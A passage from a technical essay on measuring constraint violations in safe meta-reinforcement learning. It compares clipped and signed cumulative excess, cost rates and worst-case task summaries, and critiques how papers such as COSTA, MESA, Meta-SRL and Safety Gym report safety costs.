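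How the agent gathers its context also affects the final cost. Guan and colleagues kept COSTA's usual encoder but replaced its exploration method with Thompson sampling, a more standard method in which the agent draws a random guess about the task, acts on it and revises its beliefs. The average cost after adaptation rose from 0.40 to 1.43 in AntDir and from 0.00 to 5.60 in CheetahWalk, where the HalfCheetah runner must keep to certain roadways.

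All these figures describe the policy after it has settled on an embedding, so they exclude the cost incurred while trying the others. AntDir has three training tasks with ten embeddings each, so the agent would run 30 exploratory episodes if it tried each embedding once. In 20 of them, it would act as if it were in the wrong task. If all 20 reached the cut-off, the agent would exceed the limit 20 times before the first evaluation episode, and the table could still show an average cost of 0.40. The true number may be much lower, but it can't be determined from the table.

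The cut-off prevents the agent from going far past the limit in a single episode, which may be all the owner needs when harm accumulates slowly. But the agent stops only after it has passed the limit, so every episode that is cut short is already a violation. Stopping is also easy in a simulator, whereas a robot halfway across a forbidden area has to get out or stay there.

Guan and colleagues write that lower safety costs call for a shorter adaptation period, and they credit COSTA with fewer violations during exploration. The tables in the conference paper report final averages, so they don't test that claim. Guan and colleagues also describe a version of COSTA without the cut-off. Including it would be the natural way to measure the cut-off's benefit, but the conference paper's table of variants leaves it out. Reporting the number of exploratory episodes and their total cost for each test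 task would settle the matter. The caption of a plot of the adapted policy should also state how many episodes came before the first one shown.

### Violations in recorded data

An agent could avoid exploring if someone else had already collected data in the test environment. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. An agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn what to avoid, but the more of them it produces, the less safe it is. *MESA* therefore uses old examples, such as accident logs from earlier robot deployments.

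MESA has three phases. In Phase 1, it uses recorded data from several training environments to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation and that can adapt quickly to new dynamics. In Phase 2, it adapts this critic with a small set of recordings from the test environment and trains a recovery policy to avoid danger. In Phase 3, the agent learns its task in the test environment, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate is too high.

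Luo and colleagues keep a running total of violations over Phase 3, starting with the first episode of online learning. This is stricter than scoring a finished policy, because early mistakes stay in the total. The experiments use two navigation problems, a cart that balances a pole, and two simulated running robots (HalfCheetah and Ant) with a joint that has lost power. Luo and colleagues report that MESA reduced violations in unseen environments by up to a factor of 2.

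The count does not include the recordings used in Phase 2, which also contain violations in the test environment. A random or untrained policy produced them. Luo and colleagues give the numbers in their description of the data:

| Test environment | Recorded steps | Violations in them | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Navigation 2 | about 200 | 36 | 18% |
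| Cartpole-Length | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah-Disabled | 40,000 | 2,400 | 6% |
| Ant-Disabled | 40,000 | 11,200 | 28% |

Adding these directly to the Phase 3 totals would be wrong. In Phase 3 an episode ends at the first violation, so each violation is one failed episode, but in the recordings episodes continue after a violation. The 40,000 steps for HalfCheetah make up 40 episodes of 1,000 steps, with an average of 60 violations per episode. For Ant the average is 280. A robot that falls over and stays down may add a violation at every step, so 280 violations could come from a single fall. For comparison with Phase 3, it is probably fairest to say that the recordings contain at most 40 failed episodes for each running robot.

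Leaving out the violations in the test recordings does not bias the comparison between MESA and two other methods that Luo and colleagues tested. One learns its critic from the test recordings alone, and the other trains one critic on all the training data and then adapts it with the same test recordings, so both benefited from the same violations as MESA. The omission does favour MESA in the comparison with the unconstrained agent, which did not use the recordings. MESA starts with knowledge gained from up to 40 crashes, and a complete account would subtract these from the violations it avoids relative to that agent.

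On HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues cut the test recordings to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of their original size. MESA still did well with a quarter, or ten episodes, which would contain about 600 violations at the original rate. Its performance declined with an eighth or less. The method therefore needed some unsafe behaviour from the test environment, but less than it was given in the main experiments.

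The accident-log argument is reasonable for a common fault. If the same joint fails on many robots of one model, the rest can learn from the crashes of the first few, and the average number of violations per robot becomes small. For a new fault, no log exists. Somebody would have to let the damaged robot move at random for ten or more episodes before the safe method could start, which is what safe exploration is supposed to prevent.

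COSTA's agent gathers its own data from the test environment, using a policy trained to be safe in some task and a cut-off, whereas MESA is given data gathered there by an untrained policy with no cut-off. The main results for both begin after this step, so they leave out any violations that occur during it. For MESA, readers can at least add these violations back, because Luo and colleagues report how many the recorded data contain.

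### When training violations can be ignored

The recordings from MESA's training environments contain far more violations than those from the test environment. The three training sets for Ant average about 113,000 violations each, or roughly 339,000 in total. Few readers would count these violations against the method, since they all happened in a simulator.

The defence is sound within limits, and counting simulated crashes could even favour the more dangerous method. Suppose one method crashes a million times in simulation and never in the test, while another crashes a thousand times in simulation and ten times in the test. People near the robot should prefer the first method, but a combined total would rank it far below the second.

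The defence depends on where the episodes ran, not on what the experimenter calls the phase. If the 339,000 violations came from real accident logs, as the motivation for MESA suggests they might, then they happened to real machines. The learning algorithm did not cause this harm, and using the logs does not add to it. But a company that deliberately collected such data to train a safe agent would have to count the violations.

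There is no separate training phase when the agent learns across tasks while it is already at work, as in the online setting of Khattar and colleagues. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the learner chooses the starting parameters for each new task as tasks arrive. The experiments are simulated, on small standard problems such as Frozen Lake and Half Cheetah, but they represent a system of this kind. Suppose such a system exceeds its budget in 40 of its first 50 tasks and in none of the next 50. An experimenter who treats the first 50 as training can report no violations, although the people who dealt with the system encountered violations in 40 of the 100 tasks.

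## Adding up violations over adaptation

Once experimenters have chosen what to measure and which episodes to count, they have a cost for every round of every test task, and they usually report one or two numbers. Suppose the agent goes through K rounds in a task, numbered 0 to K − 1, with the same number of episodes in each. Let C_k be the average cost per episode in round k, and d the budget. There are four common ways to combine the rounds:

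- total cost: Σ C_k
- mean cost per episode: (1/K) Σ C_k
- signed cumulative excess: Σ (C_k − d)
- clipped cumulative excess: Σ max(0, C_k − d)

For the invented example from the first section, with a budget of 25 and five rounds, they give these results:

| Task | Total cost | Mean cost | Signed excess | Clipped excess | Rounds over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | −75 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
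| B | 84 | 16.8 | −41 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| C | 132 | 26.4 | +7 | 20 | 2 of 5 |
| D | 155 | 31 | +30 | 30 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 421 | 21.05 | −79 | 50 | 7 of 20 |

(With ten episodes per round, the totals and excesses would be ten times larger.)

The agent exceeded the budget in 7 of the 20 task-rounds, by a total of 50, although it is well within budget by both the mean and the signed excess. The signed excess is K times the gap between the mean cost and the budget, so a paper that compares mean cost with a limit in effect uses the signed measure.

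The difference between 50 and −79 comes from rounds in which the agent stayed below its budget. In task C, rounds 2 to 4 are below budget by 1, 5 and 7, which reduces the excess from 20 to 7. The other 116 comes from tasks A and B, where caution in one task offsets harm in another. These offsets lower the total without reducing the harm.

### Error cancellation in the theory of constrained learning

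The distinction comes from work on agents that learn a single constrained task from scratch. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) lets an agent violate its constraints while it learns, as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The paper defines both sums and points out that a bound on the clipped sum is also a bound on the signed one, because clipping never lowers a term. The reverse doesn't hold, because the signed sum allows "error cancellations".

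They analysed four algorithms. Two solve a linear program in each episode, which takes a lot of computation in large environments, and for these they proved bounds on the clipped sum. The other two are Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty weight on the cost during learning. For these they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better. This limitation matters because many practical algorithms are Lagrangian.

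*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a clipped bound is useful because it limits the number of bad episodes. If the clipped sum is at most B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. In the invented example, a clipped sum of 50 means that at most 10 task-rounds were over budget by 5 or more (the true number is 6). The signed sum of −79 gives much weaker assurance, because an agent that exceeded the budget by 5 in 14 of the 20 task-rounds and had no cost in the other six would have a signed sum of −80.

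Müller and colleagues also gave a Lagrangian-type method with a bound on clipped violations. It needs a policy known in advance to be strictly safe, which the agent plays for an initial stretch to learn about its environment. This stretch adds nothing to the clipped sum, but it lowers the signed sum and so could offset later violations. Efroni and colleagues describe a similar but deliberate approach, "conservative exploration", in which the agent plays a known baseline to build up a budget for exploratory actions. A meta-policy that is safe in every task would also lower the signed sum in round 0, which could hide unsafe exploration in rounds 1 and 2.

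Later work removed the need for a known safe policy. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) proved a clipped bound for an efficient Lagrangian method, but it grows almost as fast as the number of episodes. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gave a tighter bound. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) compared these results and claimed a bound that hardly grows. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

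| Work | Growth of the clipped bound over K episodes | Increase when the run is 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √K | 10 times |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | 10 times |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | 72 times |
| *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* | √K | 10 times |
| Zuo and colleagues | near-constant | hardly any |

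None of these bounds is much use for a meta-test with five rounds. With K^0.93, the bound on average violation per episode halves only when the run is about 20,000 times longer. The constant in Zuo and colleagues' bound may also be very large, because their proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode of an initial stretch. The length of that stretch doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, and for five-step episodes that power is already about two million. An agent could therefore violate its constraint in every round of a short adaptation and still satisfy the theorem. Experimenters in meta-reinforcement learning can use the measure from this literature, but they can't rely on its guarantees.

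### Algorithms that oscillate around the limit

Lagrangian methods do well on the signed measure for a simple reason. Let λ be the weight on the cost. After each episode the algorithm updates it with a step size η:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η (C_k − d)

The weight rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under. Adding up the updates over K episodes and rearranging gives:

Σ (C_k − d) = (λ_K − λ_0) / η

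The signed excess depends only on where the weight started and where it ended. If the weight stays within a fixed range, the signed excess does too, however wildly the costs swing in between. (Real algorithms also stop the weight from falling below zero. The left side can then be smaller than the right, but not larger.)

The costs often do swing. While the weight is low, the agent pursues reward and exceeds the budget, so the weight rises until the agent becomes overcautious, and then it falls again. Suppose an agent alternates between costs of 45 and 5 with a budget of 25. After 100 episodes its clipped excess is 1,000, but its signed excess is 0 because the 50 episodes that were 20 under budget cancel the 50 that were 20 over.

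In 2024, Müller and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a small simulation. They generated a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the constraint conflict with the reward. They then compared the plain Lagrangian algorithm of Efroni and colleagues with their own version, which adds terms that damp the oscillation. They tried six hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs. The plain algorithm did better on the signed measure but worse on the clipped one, because it kept violating the constraint as the episodes went on. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster but did not make the oscillations smaller.

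This shows that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. We can't infer how often that happens, because the environment was built to produce oscillation, which is less likely when reward and safety hardly conflict.

A common remedy is to add a safety margin by aiming for a stricter limit than the real one. Zuo and colleagues point out that earlier proofs used the sum of the margins to offset the sum of the errors, and that this fails when rounds under budget can't cancel out rounds over it. Suppose an agent overshoots whatever limit it aims for by 9 in round 0 and by 1 in each of the next three rounds. With a margin of 3 in every round, it goes over the real budget by 6 in round 0 and stays under it by 2 in each later round. The signed sum is 0, but the clipped sum is 6. With a margin of 9 in round 0 and 1 in each later round, the clipped sum is 0. The margins add up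 to 12 in both cases, but the second set puts most of the caution in round 0, when the agent knows least about the task.

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, applies this principle with a margin that starts large and shrinks no faster than the errors. In simulations with 20 states, its clipped sum stayed almost flat, while the plain Lagrangian method and a more recent competitor oscillated and kept accumulating violations. In exchange, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward when the limit was fixed. But the theoretical margin was too conservative, so they scaled it down by a factor of 100,000 for these runs. The experiments therefore support the general idea more than the theorem.

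Cancellation can also inflate the reward curve. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that, in its setting, the policy in use can earn more than the best feasible policy only in rounds that exceed the cost limit, and by at most a fixed multiple of the excess. If that multiple is 2, an excess of 15 units of cost could bring up to 30 extra units of reward. An agent that breaks its limit half the time may therefore look both safe and unusually capable when the experimenter averages reward and cost over all rounds. Müller and colleagues saw something like this in their simulation, where the policies could earn more on average than the best safe policy because they were unsafe on average.

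### Averages of policies and averages of runs

Theorists often state a guarantee for the average of all the policies an algorithm has used, meaning a mixture in which the agent draws one of the K policies at random for each episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the mean of the policies' costs, so the mixture is feasible whenever the signed excess is zero or less. For the agent that alternates between 45 and 5, the mixture has an expected cost of 25 and meets the limit, although half of its policies are far over it.

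In task C, suppose the agent continues for five more rounds, each with a cost of 18. The mixture of its ten policies then has an expected cost of 22.2, which is feasible. But an agent that deployed this mixture would keep returning to its meta-policy, with a cost of 40, in one episode out of ten. The mixture's feasibility depends only on its average cost, so it doesn't show whether any particular policy is safe to run.

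*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) describes a warehouse application in which this problem extends to several constraints at once. The constraints can be nearly satisfied on average while individual policies violate different ones. The paper proposes clipping each violation at zero before averaging. Because a clipped violation is never negative, the average can be close to zero only if most of the policies come close to satisfying the constraints, and the designer can then pick one of those.

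A mixture can also be the policy that the agent actually runs. In Ni and Kamgarpour's *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), the agent mixes a baseline policy with a new candidate, and according to a lemma, every mixture used during the search satisfies the constraints with high probability. If the baseline has a weight of 75 percent, the agent runs it three times on average before it tries the candidate. When every mixture complies, the clipped excess is zero even if the candidate alone is over budget, so a paper that reports a clipped sum should state which policies' excess it clips.

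The order of averaging and clipping also matters when combining seeds. If the cost limit is 25 and one run has costs of 45, 5, 45, 5 while another has 5, 45, 5, 45, the average of the two curves is a flat line at 25, so clipping after averaging gives an excess of zero. Clipping each run first gives an average excess of 10 per episode. Many papers plot the mean over seeds, so a smooth curve near the limit could hide large oscillations in every run.

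Clipping too early counts random variation as violation. Suppose a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit of 25, and the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 10. The average of ten episodes then has a standard error of about 3.2. With roughly normal errors, the clipped excess averages about 1.3 per round, even though the policy complies. Over 20 task-rounds this adds up to about 25, half the clipped excess in the invented example. More episodes per round reduce the bias. Clipping single episodes would raise the total further. That is appropriate if each episode over budget does harm, but it overestimates how far the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit.

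### Longer runs and Safety Gym's cost rate

Any average over adaptation also depends on when the experimenter stops. In task C, the mean cost over five rounds is 26.4, which is above the budget of 25. A sixth round at a cost of 18 lowers the mean to 25, and after ten rounds it is 22.2. The agent's behaviour in rounds 0 and 1 is the same whichever stopping point is used. The signed excess falls from +7 to 0 and then to −28, while the clipped excess stays at 20.

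Dividing the clipped excess by the number of rounds brings the problem back, since 20 over five rounds is 4 per round and over ten rounds is 2. Including evaluation episodes in the average has the same effect, and the more episodes the experimenter uses to evaluate the final policy, the milder a harmful start looks. With ten episodes per round, the first five rounds of task C have a total cost of 1,320, or 26.4 per episode. Pooling them with 100 evaluation episodes at a cost of 18 each lowers the mean to 20.8.

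The main precedent for counting cost over all of learning is Safety Gym. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) presented the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints during training. In the accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a measure that covers all of the agent's actual experience, including the episodes it learns from. They chose the cost rate:

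ρ = total cost / total number of steps

If episodes last T steps on average, the average cost per episode is within the budget d when ρ × T ≤ d, where ρ is the cost rate. The agent in the invented example has a cost rate of 0.2105 over all four tasks. With 100-step episodes, its average cost per episode is 0.2105 × 100 = 21.05, which is within the budget.

Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on 18 environments with three seeds each. They scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, scores 1 on every measure.

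| Algorithm | Violation of the final policy | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed about 98 percent of the violation in their final policies, but their cost rate over all of training was still about a quarter of PPO's. Some of that quarter is harm from early training, and some is cost that the budget allows, because an agent exactly at its limit has a positive cost rate but no violation. The cost rate can't separate the two, but a clipped sum over training could. The two Lagrangian methods also rank in opposite orders in the two columns, though with three seeds the gap may be noise.

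Ray and colleagues deliberately count permitted cost, arguing that equal sums of costs usually mean equal amounts of risk, so a measure should include all costs and not just those above the threshold. In the invented example, A and B both have a clipped excess of zero, but their total costs are 50 and 84. If each unit is a scrape against a wall, A is better. But in the same paper they defend constraints by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer. If that is true of a given cost, the difference between A and B matters little and the clipped sum is the better measure. Reporting both total cost and clipped excess would serve readers who hold either view.

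They also acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate: a much longer run could "average away" early harm, and a run with large oscillations can have the same rate as a steady one. Both problems matter less in their experiments, which compare runs of similar length on the same environments. In a meta-test, experimenters can often choose the number of rounds, so the total cost and the number of rounds are more informative than their ratio.

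### Safety over a sequence of tasks

The total matters most when the agent never leaves its learning phase. Yuan, Xu and Zhu study this case for physical agents such as mobile robots in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*. Tasks arrive in sequence, and each depends probabilistically on the one before. The learner treats choosing the starting parameters as another reinforcement learning problem, in which the current task is the state and the parameters for the next task are the action.

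For safety, they mask the learned policy to reduce the probability of unsafe actions to a sufficiently small value. They compared this method with variants of two earlier methods and with Meta SRL, apparently the approach of Khattar and colleagues. Khattar and colleagues bound the violation averaged over tasks, so a safe task can make up for an unsafe one, whereas the masked method aims for all-time safety, which applies at every moment of every task.

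If the aim is no unsafe actions at all, the budget is zero. Costs can't be negative in the usual set-up, so no round can come in under budget and offset violations in another, and the total cost, the signed excess and the clipped excess are all equal. Averaging over many episodes can still make the violations look negligible. Suppose the mask leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unsafe action at each step, and the robot works through 100 tasks of ten episodes with 1,000 steps each. Only about 1 percent of the episodes contain an unsafe action, but the robot takes about ten unsafe actions over the million steps. For a system like this, it makes sense to plot the running total across all tasks, since we can only judge whether the chance of an unsafe action is "sufficiently small" if we consider how many steps the system will take.

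### When a cautious round can pay for a harmful one

In some applications the signed sum is the right measure. Suppose a robot runs on a battery that a solar panel recharges by 25 units per round, and the cost is the energy it uses. Energy saved in one round is available in the next, so a round that uses less than 25 units can offset one that uses more. The order of the rounds still matters. In task C the running signed excess is 15, 20, 19, 14 and 7, so the battery must start with at least 20 units in reserve, or the robot will stop in round 1. The experimenter should report the peak of the running sum as well as its final value.

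When the allowance is a fixed total, it should be compared with the total cost over the whole adaptation. Suppose a safety officer lets an inspection robot expose nearby workers to at most 125 units of radiation during adaptation. The round in which the exposure occurs doesn't matter, so clipping each round would be wrong. Using the signed excess over a per-round budget would also be wrong, because a longer adaptation doesn't raise the allowance. In task C, the robot has used 132 units after five rounds and 222 after ten, so it gets further over the limit, while its signed excess against a budget of 25 per round falls from +7 to −28.

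The signed sum is wrong when unused budget has no value to the person who bears the harm. Zuo and colleagues give two examples: a power grid, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible injury. The clipped sum suits the grid fairly well, because stress builds up whenever the load is over the threshold. It suits anaesthesia less well, because it treats one breach of 20 as equal to twenty breaches of 1, and the patient may survive only the smaller breaches. For such harms, the largest excess in any round is more informative. It is 15 in task C and 9 in task D, so task C is worse by this measure, whereas task D is worse by clipped sum.

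## Average and worst case across test tasks

The rounds of adaptation in one task usually affect the same people, but different test tasks represent different homes, hospitals or warehouses. If a robot keeps bumping into one family, its safe behaviour in other homes doesn't help them. Few papers have room for thirty separate curves per method, so they have to summarise constraint violations across tasks, and the summary can hide one dangerous task.

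### Five summaries of the same costs

Suppose an experiment has n test tasks. In a given round, let C_i be the average cost per episode in task i, and d_i the budget there. An experimenter could report any of the following:

- task mean: (1/n) Σ C_i
- mean clipped excess: (1/n) Σ max(0, C_i − d_i)
- share of tasks over budget: the fraction of tasks with C_i > d_i
- tail mean: the average of C_i over a stated worst fraction α of the tasks, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR)
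- maximum: the largest C_i

For the invented example, with a budget of 25 in all four tasks, they give these results:

| Summary | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mean | 25 | 23 | 20.5 | 18.75 | 18 |
| Mean clipped excess | 5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Share of tasks over budget | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Tail mean, worst half | 35 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 23.5 |
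| Maximum | 40 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 29 |

The mean across tasks starts at the budget and then falls, so a paper that plotted only the mean could report that the agent stayed within budget throughout, even though the maximum across tasks is over budget in every round.

The tail mean is stricter than the task mean, but it still falls below the budget in round 4, when task D has a cost of 29. The worst half is then C and D, and C is 7 under budget while D is only 4 over. The worst quarter would be D alone, so its mean would equal the maximum. Clipping each excess at zero before averaging over the tail also reveals the violation, giving 2 for the worst half in round 4. Since the final policy looks safe at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.25, experimenters should choose α before they see the results.

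At the end, 25 percent of tasks are over budget, but 50 percent are over budget in at least one round. Neither percentage measures how far over budget the tasks went.

The curve of the maximum can also mislead because it may not follow a single task. Here, the maximum comes from task C in round 0 and from task D afterwards. It falls from 40 to 34 between rounds 0 and 1, which looks like progress, but the cost in task D rises from 30 to 34.

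If budgets differ between tasks, the largest cost may not be the largest violation. For example, a cost of 45 is within a budget of 50, but a cost of 15 exceeds a budget of 10. Reporting the largest excess over budget, C_i − d_i, makes more sense in that case.

### The task-averaged constraint violation

The first guarantees in this field concerned an average. Khattar and colleagues define the task-averaged constraint violation over T tasks as

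(1/T) Σ (E[C_t(π̂_t)] − d_t)

where π̂_t is the returned policy in task t. If the agent in the invented example returns its round-4 policy, the signed excesses are −15, −10, −7 and +4, and their average is −7. The average clipped excess is +1.

On this point their theorem is stronger than their definition. Within each task, the agent runs an algorithm called CRPO. At each step, CRPO raises the reward if the estimated costs are within their limits plus a small tolerance, and otherwise lowers one of the costs that is too high. After M steps with learning rate η, and assuming exact estimates of how good each action is, the excess in task t is at most

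B_t = 2K_t / (ηM) + 4η c² |S||A| / (1 − γ)³

Here K_t measures how far the best policy for the task is from the policy the agent started with, c is the largest possible reward or cost per step, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Neither term can be negative. If the signed excess is at most B_t, and B_t is at least zero, the clipped excess is also at most B_t. Khattar and colleagues bound the average violation by averaging bounds of this kind, so their result also covers the average clipped excess, in which a very safe task can't cancel an unsafe one.

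The averaged bound still gives little information about the worst task. Suppose it guarantees an average clipped excess of at most 0.5 over 100 tasks. Then at most 10 percent of the tasks can exceed their budget by 5 or more, but a single task could exceed its budget by 50 if the other 99 comply.

Unusual tasks are most at risk, because B_t grows with K_t. Suppose K_t is 1 in 99 tasks and 100 in the last. With the same learning rate and number of steps, the first term of the bound is 100 times as large in the last task as in any other, but that task only about doubles the term's average. Khattar and colleagues also use an average to measure how similar the tasks in a family are, choosing the starting policy that minimizes the average K_t. A family with one very unusual task can therefore count as fairly similar.

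Similarity also limits what the agent gains from seeing more tasks. In the simplest version of the theorem, where the learner knows each task's best policy once the task is over, the averaged bound is proportional to

(1/√M) × √(log T / T + D²)

where D² is that smallest average of K_t. As the number of tasks T grows, log T / T vanishes and D² remains. After that, only longer adaptation tightens the bound, and it takes four times as many steps to halve it.

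The cost of the returned policy π̂_t also excludes many adaptation steps. In the proof, it is an average over only the steps at which CRPO was raising the reward because the estimated costs were within tolerance. The average omits the steps at which CRPO found a violation and tried to correct it, and the proof allows these to make up half of the total. An agent could therefore spend half its adaptation over the limit without affecting the measure.

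### Four environments and one test task

Khattar and colleagues tested their method, Meta-SRL, in four environments. In each, they generated one set of similar tasks and one set of less similar tasks.

| Environment | Tasks | Source of cost | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, a 4 by 4 grid of ice and holes | 10 | falling into a hole | nine grids differ from the first in one cell | chance of ice per cell between 0.3 and 0.7 |
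| Acrobot, a swinging arm with two links | 50 | a link swinging in a prohibited direction | small random changes to masses, centres of gravity and limits (variance 0.1) | larger changes (variance 0.3) |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | head too far from a set height | target speeds from 0.35 to 0.65 m/s | target speeds from 0 to 1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 250 | arm joints too far from 45 degrees | walking directions within 45 degrees of straight ahead | the same range |

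The paper gives two identical ranges for the humanoid. This is probably a misprint, since the environment allows directions up to 90 degrees to either side, but it makes the humanoid results hard to use as evidence about similarity.

The comparison methods differ from Meta-SRL in the policy the agent starts a new task with. One starts with a random policy, one reuses the policy from another task, and two take plain averages of earlier policies. When tasks were similar, reusing an old policy worked about as well as Meta-SRL in Frozen Lake and Acrobot. When tasks were less similar, Meta-SRL met the constraints sooner. In Acrobot, the reused policy earned high rewards on these less similar tasks but broke both constraints, and in Half-Cheetah it failed to meet the constraint within ten steps.

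Khattar and colleagues describe training each method on a sequence of tasks, then running it ten times on the test task and plotting the cost at each step of adaptation. These plots don't measure the quantity in the theorem. They include the early steps, which the task-averaged violation leaves out. But the spread around the curves comes from ten runs on the same task, so it doesn't show how much the cost varies between tasks. The plots therefore show neither an average nor a worst case across test tasks.

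The dashed line for the limit is also an average, which Khattar and colleagues label "averaged thresholds". In Frozen Lake the limit is 0.3 in every task, so averaging changes nothing, but in Acrobot the limits vary. Suppose two tasks have limits of 20 and 30, and the line is at their average of 25. A cost of 24 in the first task would then appear below the line although it is 4 over the limit. If the plotted line is an average over tasks, the Acrobot curves don't show whether the agent stayed within the limit in the test task. Plotting that task's own limit would show this.

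### A constraint for every task

Ni and Kamgarpour divide earlier methods into two groups. Those of Khattar and colleagues and of Cho and Sun satisfy the constraints in expectation over tasks, while Xu and Zhu impose them uniformly across tasks. In meta-training, Xu and Zhu maximise the average reward after one adaptation step, subject to

C_τ(φ) ≤ d_τ + δ for every task τ

where C_τ(φ) is the cost of the meta-policy in task τ and δ is a slack that the designer chooses. The reward is an average, so a good task can make up for a poor one, but each task has to satisfy the cost limit by itself. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Xu and Zhu enforce this by following, at each step, the gradient for the task in which the current policy has the largest violation.

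The guarantee also applies to each task. Xu and Zhu prove that the adapted policy exceeds its limit by at most δ in every task, for any δ between 0 and

G = 4γ α A R / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, R is apparently a measure of how widely the tasks are spread, and α and A are constants (this α is not the tail fraction). With δ = 0, the adapted policy meets the limit in every task, but the guarantee for the reward is weaker because the policy is compared only with the best policies that stay below the limit by a margin of G. With δ = G, it is compared with the best policies that meet the limit, but it may exceed the limit by up to G.

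G may be very large. With γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ / (1 − γ)² is 39,600, so G will exceed the limit unless the tasks are nearly identical or the constants are tiny. Since total cost can't be negative, no policy can then be G below the limit, and the reward guarantee for δ = 0 is vacuous. The safety guarantee still holds if the meta-policy meets the limit in every task and the agent knows the test task.

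Xu and Zhu ran experiments in six simulated environments. Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper are locomotion problems, while Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle are collision-avoidance problems. They compared their method with Meta-CPO, Meta-CRPO, and MAML with a cost penalty. Their conference slides plot the average reward across tasks and the highest accumulated cost in any task for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle. The meta-training curves show results on validation tasks after one adaptation step. The meta-test curves run from step 0, before any adaptation, to step 15.

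This is the most informative published plot for checking anytime safety. If the maximum stays below the line at all 16 points, every test task was within the limit at every step. Reporting that 0 percent of tasks went over budget would establish the same thing, but the maximum also shows how close the worst task came to the limit. Xu and Zhu report that their method strictly complies with the constraint and earns higher rewards than earlier methods.

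The gaps between methods differ a lot between the two environments. In the meta-test, the cost axis covers about 9.5 to 12.5 for Half-Cheetah and about 5 to 25 for Point-Circle. If no curve runs off the plot, the methods' costs on their worst Half-Cheetah tasks stayed within about three units of each other throughout adaptation.

The maximum is also a harder standard for Meta-CPO, which constrains costs averaged over tasks in meta-training. A method that met its limit on average but exceeded it in one task would satisfy the constraint used in its meta-training and still appear above the line. Adding the mean cost to the plot would show whether Meta-CPO exceeded the limit on average or only by Xu and Zhu's measure, the maximum.

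As with clipping, it matters whether the experimenter takes the maximum before or after averaging over seeds. Suppose two tasks each have a cost limit of 25. Their costs are 30 and 20 with one seed, and 20 and 30 with another. Averaging over seeds first gives both tasks a cost of 25, so the maximum is 25. Taking the maximum first gives 30 for each seed, so the average maximum is 30. The slides don't specify the order. Taking the maximum first seems better for a safety claim, since a company would deploy the product of one training run, and in both runs one task was over the limit. But it is more sensitive to noise in the individual estimates.

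Xu and Zhu average the reward across test tasks but take the maximum of the cost. This is easy to defend, because a low reward in one task is usually disappointing but not harmful. However, the two curves can't show in which tasks the agent gave up reward to stay safe. An agent could satisfy the constraints in the hardest tasks by barely moving, and the average reward might fall only slightly. Separate panels for hard tasks, like those of Li and colleagues, would show this.

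### Tail means over tasks

A tail mean falls between the average and the maximum. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) introduced it to meta-reinforcement learning in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, for rewards rather than costs, because a product with high average performance might still work badly for some clients. They compute the expected return in each task, then average over the worst fraction α of tasks. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the expected return in the worst task. For costs, the worst tasks are those with the highest cost.

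Greenberg and colleagues average over episodes within each task before they select the tail. Selecting the tail from single episodes can pick out a different task. Suppose there are two tasks with equally many episodes. Every episode in task X has a cost of 30, while in task Y one episode in ten has a cost of 100 and the rest have none. The worst half of the tasks is X, with an average of 30, but the worst 5 percent of all episodes come entirely from Y, with an average of 100. With a budget of 25, X breaks a limit on expected cost and Y, which averages 10, doesn't, so a tail over tasks is the better match for a CMDP. A tail over episodes is more suitable if rare severe episodes are the main concern.

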